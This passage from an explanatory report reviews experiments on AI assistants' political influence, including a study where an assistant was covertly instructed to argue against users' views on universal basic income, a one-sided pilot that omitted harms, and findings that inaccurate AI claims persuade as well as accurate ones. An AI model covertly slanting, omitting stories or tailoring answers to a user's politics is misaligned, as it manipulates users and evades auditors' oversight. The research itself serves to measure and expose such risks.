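Post readers chose their own questions. Those with AI answers made an average of 2.3 searches during the study, and the tool answered each from the paper's archive. The voter gets her digest without asking a question, so her assistant chooses the topics as well as the articles, using months of notes about her.

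The Post's archive also limited how far two readers' answers could diverge, because every article came from the same newsroom. A general assistant can choose among partisan outlets, campaign websites and local papers. Lee and colleagues point out that an assistant could cover many topics while relying on only a few publishers.

Most importantly, the Post experiment measured topics rather than political viewpoints. The voter and her neighbor would have counted as consuming the same information about the audit even if their assistants had described it in opposite ways. If each assistant had picked sources to suit its user, political scientists would call this a filter bubble, but the experiment couldn't have detected it.

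Researchers would have to label the sources and claims in each answer to measure viewpoints. They could then randomly assign people to use the same assistant with or without memory, and compare the two groups' digests.

### How the three claims apply to assistants

The best-supported claim is that selection can change political opinions, though usually by a small amount. Both experiments on X found such changes, and a digest is also a selection. But neither experiment showed that narrowness caused the change. X's algorithm increased the number of conservative posts Democrats saw, and Piccardi and colleagues varied hostility rather than the balance between the parties. The experiments that varied like-minded content found little or no effect. The voter therefore has less reason to worry about how many stories come from her own side than about how many are hostile and whether the whole selection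 leans one way. These studies may also understate an assistant's influence, because an assistant, unlike a feed, can argue with its user.

The evidence is mixed on whether personalization by an assistant narrows what people see. Google's results were less partisan than people's own choices, and the Post's AI answers broadened the range of topics. But Facebook's algorithm reduced content from politically mixed sources, and several chatbots already adjust their answers to the user's politics. The outcome probably depends on the design. An assistant that ranks by clicks would reproduce its users' partisan choices, while one that reserves space for important news outside their interests could show them a broader selection than they would choose themselves.

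No one has tested whether an assistant's effects last. A company could do so by randomly giving half of its new users a digest based on what the assistant remembers about them and the other half a standard digest. After six months, it could give everyone the standard digest, then survey both groups again six months later. The company would need new users because the results from X suggest that switching personalization off reveals little about people who have already used it for years.

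## Whether a slanted assistant changes its user's views

The company behind the voter's assistant could secretly instruct it to favor her candidate's opponent. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a similar situation with a policy instead of a candidate. They built an assistant with web search, a voice mode and a daily digest, and had it argue quietly against its users' views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

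### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who already used another AI system could transfer their preferences from it. For the first four weeks, everyone used the ordinary assistant, and the researchers paid them to complete weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

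Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people got the stealth assistant. When a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, it could add one or two sentences against the user's position on UBI, at most once per conversation.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

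| Shift toward the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Support for or against a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 51st, and a shift of 0.36 would move them to the 64th. The stealth effect on the index was barely statistically significant. The estimate of 1 percentage point is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, because its plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

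Users of the slanted assistant partly noticed the slant. Compared with people who had the ordinary assistant, they rated theirs as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that slanted its assistant more strongly might therefore lose more customers, even if it changed more users' views.

### Why so little got through

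The stealth group's assistant argued about UBI only when the subject came up, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and put suggestions for conversations about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention of UBI, but only 44% had had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

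Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because it comes up easily in conversation. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.04% for abortion. About 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections. They also cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.5% were about elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

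However, rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If each of these people had changed their views as much as those in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), but it was less than a fifth of that. People who had more conversations containing an argument also didn't change their views more.

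The stealth arguments were also short. Sentences naming UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people whose conversations had given the assistant a chance to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This suggests that the effect fades quickly, but these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

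### What a news digest could do differently

A daily political digest gives a slanted assistant a chance to influence its user every morning, without waiting for politics to come up in conversation. The digest can also favor a candidate without arguing for him, by leaving out every story that embarrasses him. The user then has no biased sentence to notice.

The experiment didn't test this type of slant. All three groups had the same digest feature, including the added economics story, and only the assistant's replies in conversation differed. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant drawing on biased sources could have a larger effect.

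The nearest evidence is a pilot the researchers ran during the first four weeks. They told the assistant to argue that social media is good for mental health, not to volunteer any harms, and to word its web searches to find favorable evidence. A comparison group got a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the UBI instruction. This shift had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the final survey, about nine weeks after the pilot ended. The pilot can't separate the effect of omission from that of argument. The researchers also paid participants to discuss social media, whereas a digest could raise its chosen subjects without payment.

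Written messages can persuade people, though less than conversations do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared conversations with 200-word messages written by the same models. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the messages moved people by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Those messages argued openly for one position, and each was nearly as long as the voter's whole digest, so a two-sentence summary would probably move people much less.

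Repetition could make up for some of this. In Baum, Berinsky and colleagues' *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), people read short articles or watched a clip with MSNBC or Fox News branding, about legalizing marijuana or breaking up technology companies. The effect of a single exposure could last up to a week, so a slanted digest could deliver its next item before the effect of the last one had worn off.

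What happens then depends on whether the effects add up. Suppose one slanted item moves the voter by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, and half of the effect fades each week. If the effects of daily items add up, they will eventually hold her about 2.1 points from where she would otherwise be:

0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.5^(1/7)) ≈ 2.1

If a new item adds nothing while the previous one still has an effect, the user's views never move more than 0.2 points. Baum and colleagues concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to measure how effects accumulate across items. The UBI experiment found no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks, but the assistant argued its side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person in the stealth group.

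Slanted selection would also be harder for outsiders to detect than covert arguments. Velez and colleagues point out that an auditor can detect covert arguments because they appear in the assistant's answers. To detect an omission, the auditor would need to know which articles the assistant had rejected. But omission works only if the voter doesn't hear the story elsewhere, and experiments that changed the selection in social media feeds mostly found small effects or none.

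### How persuasive open argument can be

The 21-point shift from one open conversation is large but broadly consistent with other research on policy questions. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in the United Kingdom on 707 political issues. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be persuasive. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

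Personalizing arguments made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. This is mildly reassuring about assistants that have detailed profiles of their users. But the models in the study had at most a person's starting opinion, reasons and background, and the participants had not come to trust them over months of use.

People's views of well-known candidates are harder to change than their views of policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that the 2,306 American participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that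 talking with the pro-Harris model for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

Fewer people changed the vote they intended to cast. In the United States, support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the model that favored her, and support for Donald Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the one that favored him. The effects in Canada were larger. Support for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when the model could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it not to.

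In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 debaters and a group of professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, got paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

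The advantage seems to come from how much the AI says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A half-page digest has no room for 37 claims about one candidate, so it would lose much of this advantage, but an assistant that answered the voter's follow-up questions would regain it.

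In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Changing minds and prompting action

An assistant could also affect an election by getting people to act on views they already hold. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on subjects such as electoral reform and facial recognition. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led participants to give more of a cash bonus to the organization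 behind the petition.

How much a version of the AI changed attitudes was only weakly related to how many petition signatures it produced. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Of those eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best at raising support for a petition but the least effective at getting signatures.

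These correlations are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to reach statistical significance. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points, which left little variation to explain. The correlations compare versions of the AI, so they don't show that people who changed their minds failed to act.

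Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Lin and colleagues found a similar division in the United States. Trump supporters rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Trump model, and Harris supporters rated themselves 2.4 points more likely after talking to the pro-Harris model. Neither model made the other side's supporters significantly less likely to vote.

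An assistant that accommodates its user's politics could therefore make her more likely to vote or donate even if it barely changed her opinions. The UBI experiment couldn't detect this effect, because its assistant always argued against the user's position and the researchers measured only attitudes.

The 2026 comparison with canvassers also measured action by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

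### When a small effect decides an election

Political advertising usually changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, but Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that even this can matter in a close race. An equally small effect from a slanted assistant can matter there too.

Suppose a state has 6 million adults, of whom 4 million vote for governor. If 8% of adults use a chatbot for election information, as Pew found nationally in October 2026, the state has 480,000 users, and 320,000 of them vote if they turn out at the average rate. If they all use the same slanted assistant, and it moves 1% of those voters from one candidate to the other, 3,200 people switch. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by 6,400 votes, or 0.16 percentage points.

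The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| None | 6,400 votes |
| Only half of the users vote | 4,800 votes |
| A quarter of users have an assistant slanted the other way | 3,200 votes |
| A third of the effect lasts until election day | About 2,100 votes |
| The assistant moves 0.2% of users instead of 1% | About 1,300 votes |
| All four changes together | 160 votes |

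The 0.2% figure may be more realistic for a race between well-known candidates. One open conversation moved people by 21 points on UBI but changed American votes for president by only about 2 points. If the effect of quiet slant shrinks in the same proportion, it would fall from 1 point to about 0.1 or 0.2. A race for sheriff, in which voters know little about either candidate, might be closer to the UBI case.

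How long an effect lasts matters less if the slant continues, because the assistant can renew the effect every morning until the election. Opposing influence from rival campaigns, friends and other news sources matters more, because it may counteract the slant. Two assistants with opposite slants and equal audiences would cancel each other out, but nobody can rely on this if one company has most of the users.

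An assistant can also change the election result by changing turnout. If it persuaded nobody but raised turnout by one percentage point among 240,000 users who favored one candidate, that candidate would gain 2,400 votes. If it did the same among the other candidate's supporters, as an accommodating assistant might, the gains would roughly cancel out.

Few races are close enough for effects this small to change the result. If margins in competitive races were spread evenly between a 10-point loss and a 10-point win for the favored candidate, a shift of 0.16 points would change about one result in 125. But some important elections are decided by less than 0.16 points. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

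*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a 2025 essay by Ben Tappin, argues that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its power to persuade each of them. In the example, if 40% of adults used an assistant with the same 1% effect for election information, it would change the margin by 32,000 votes, which could decide a race with a margin of 0.8 points.
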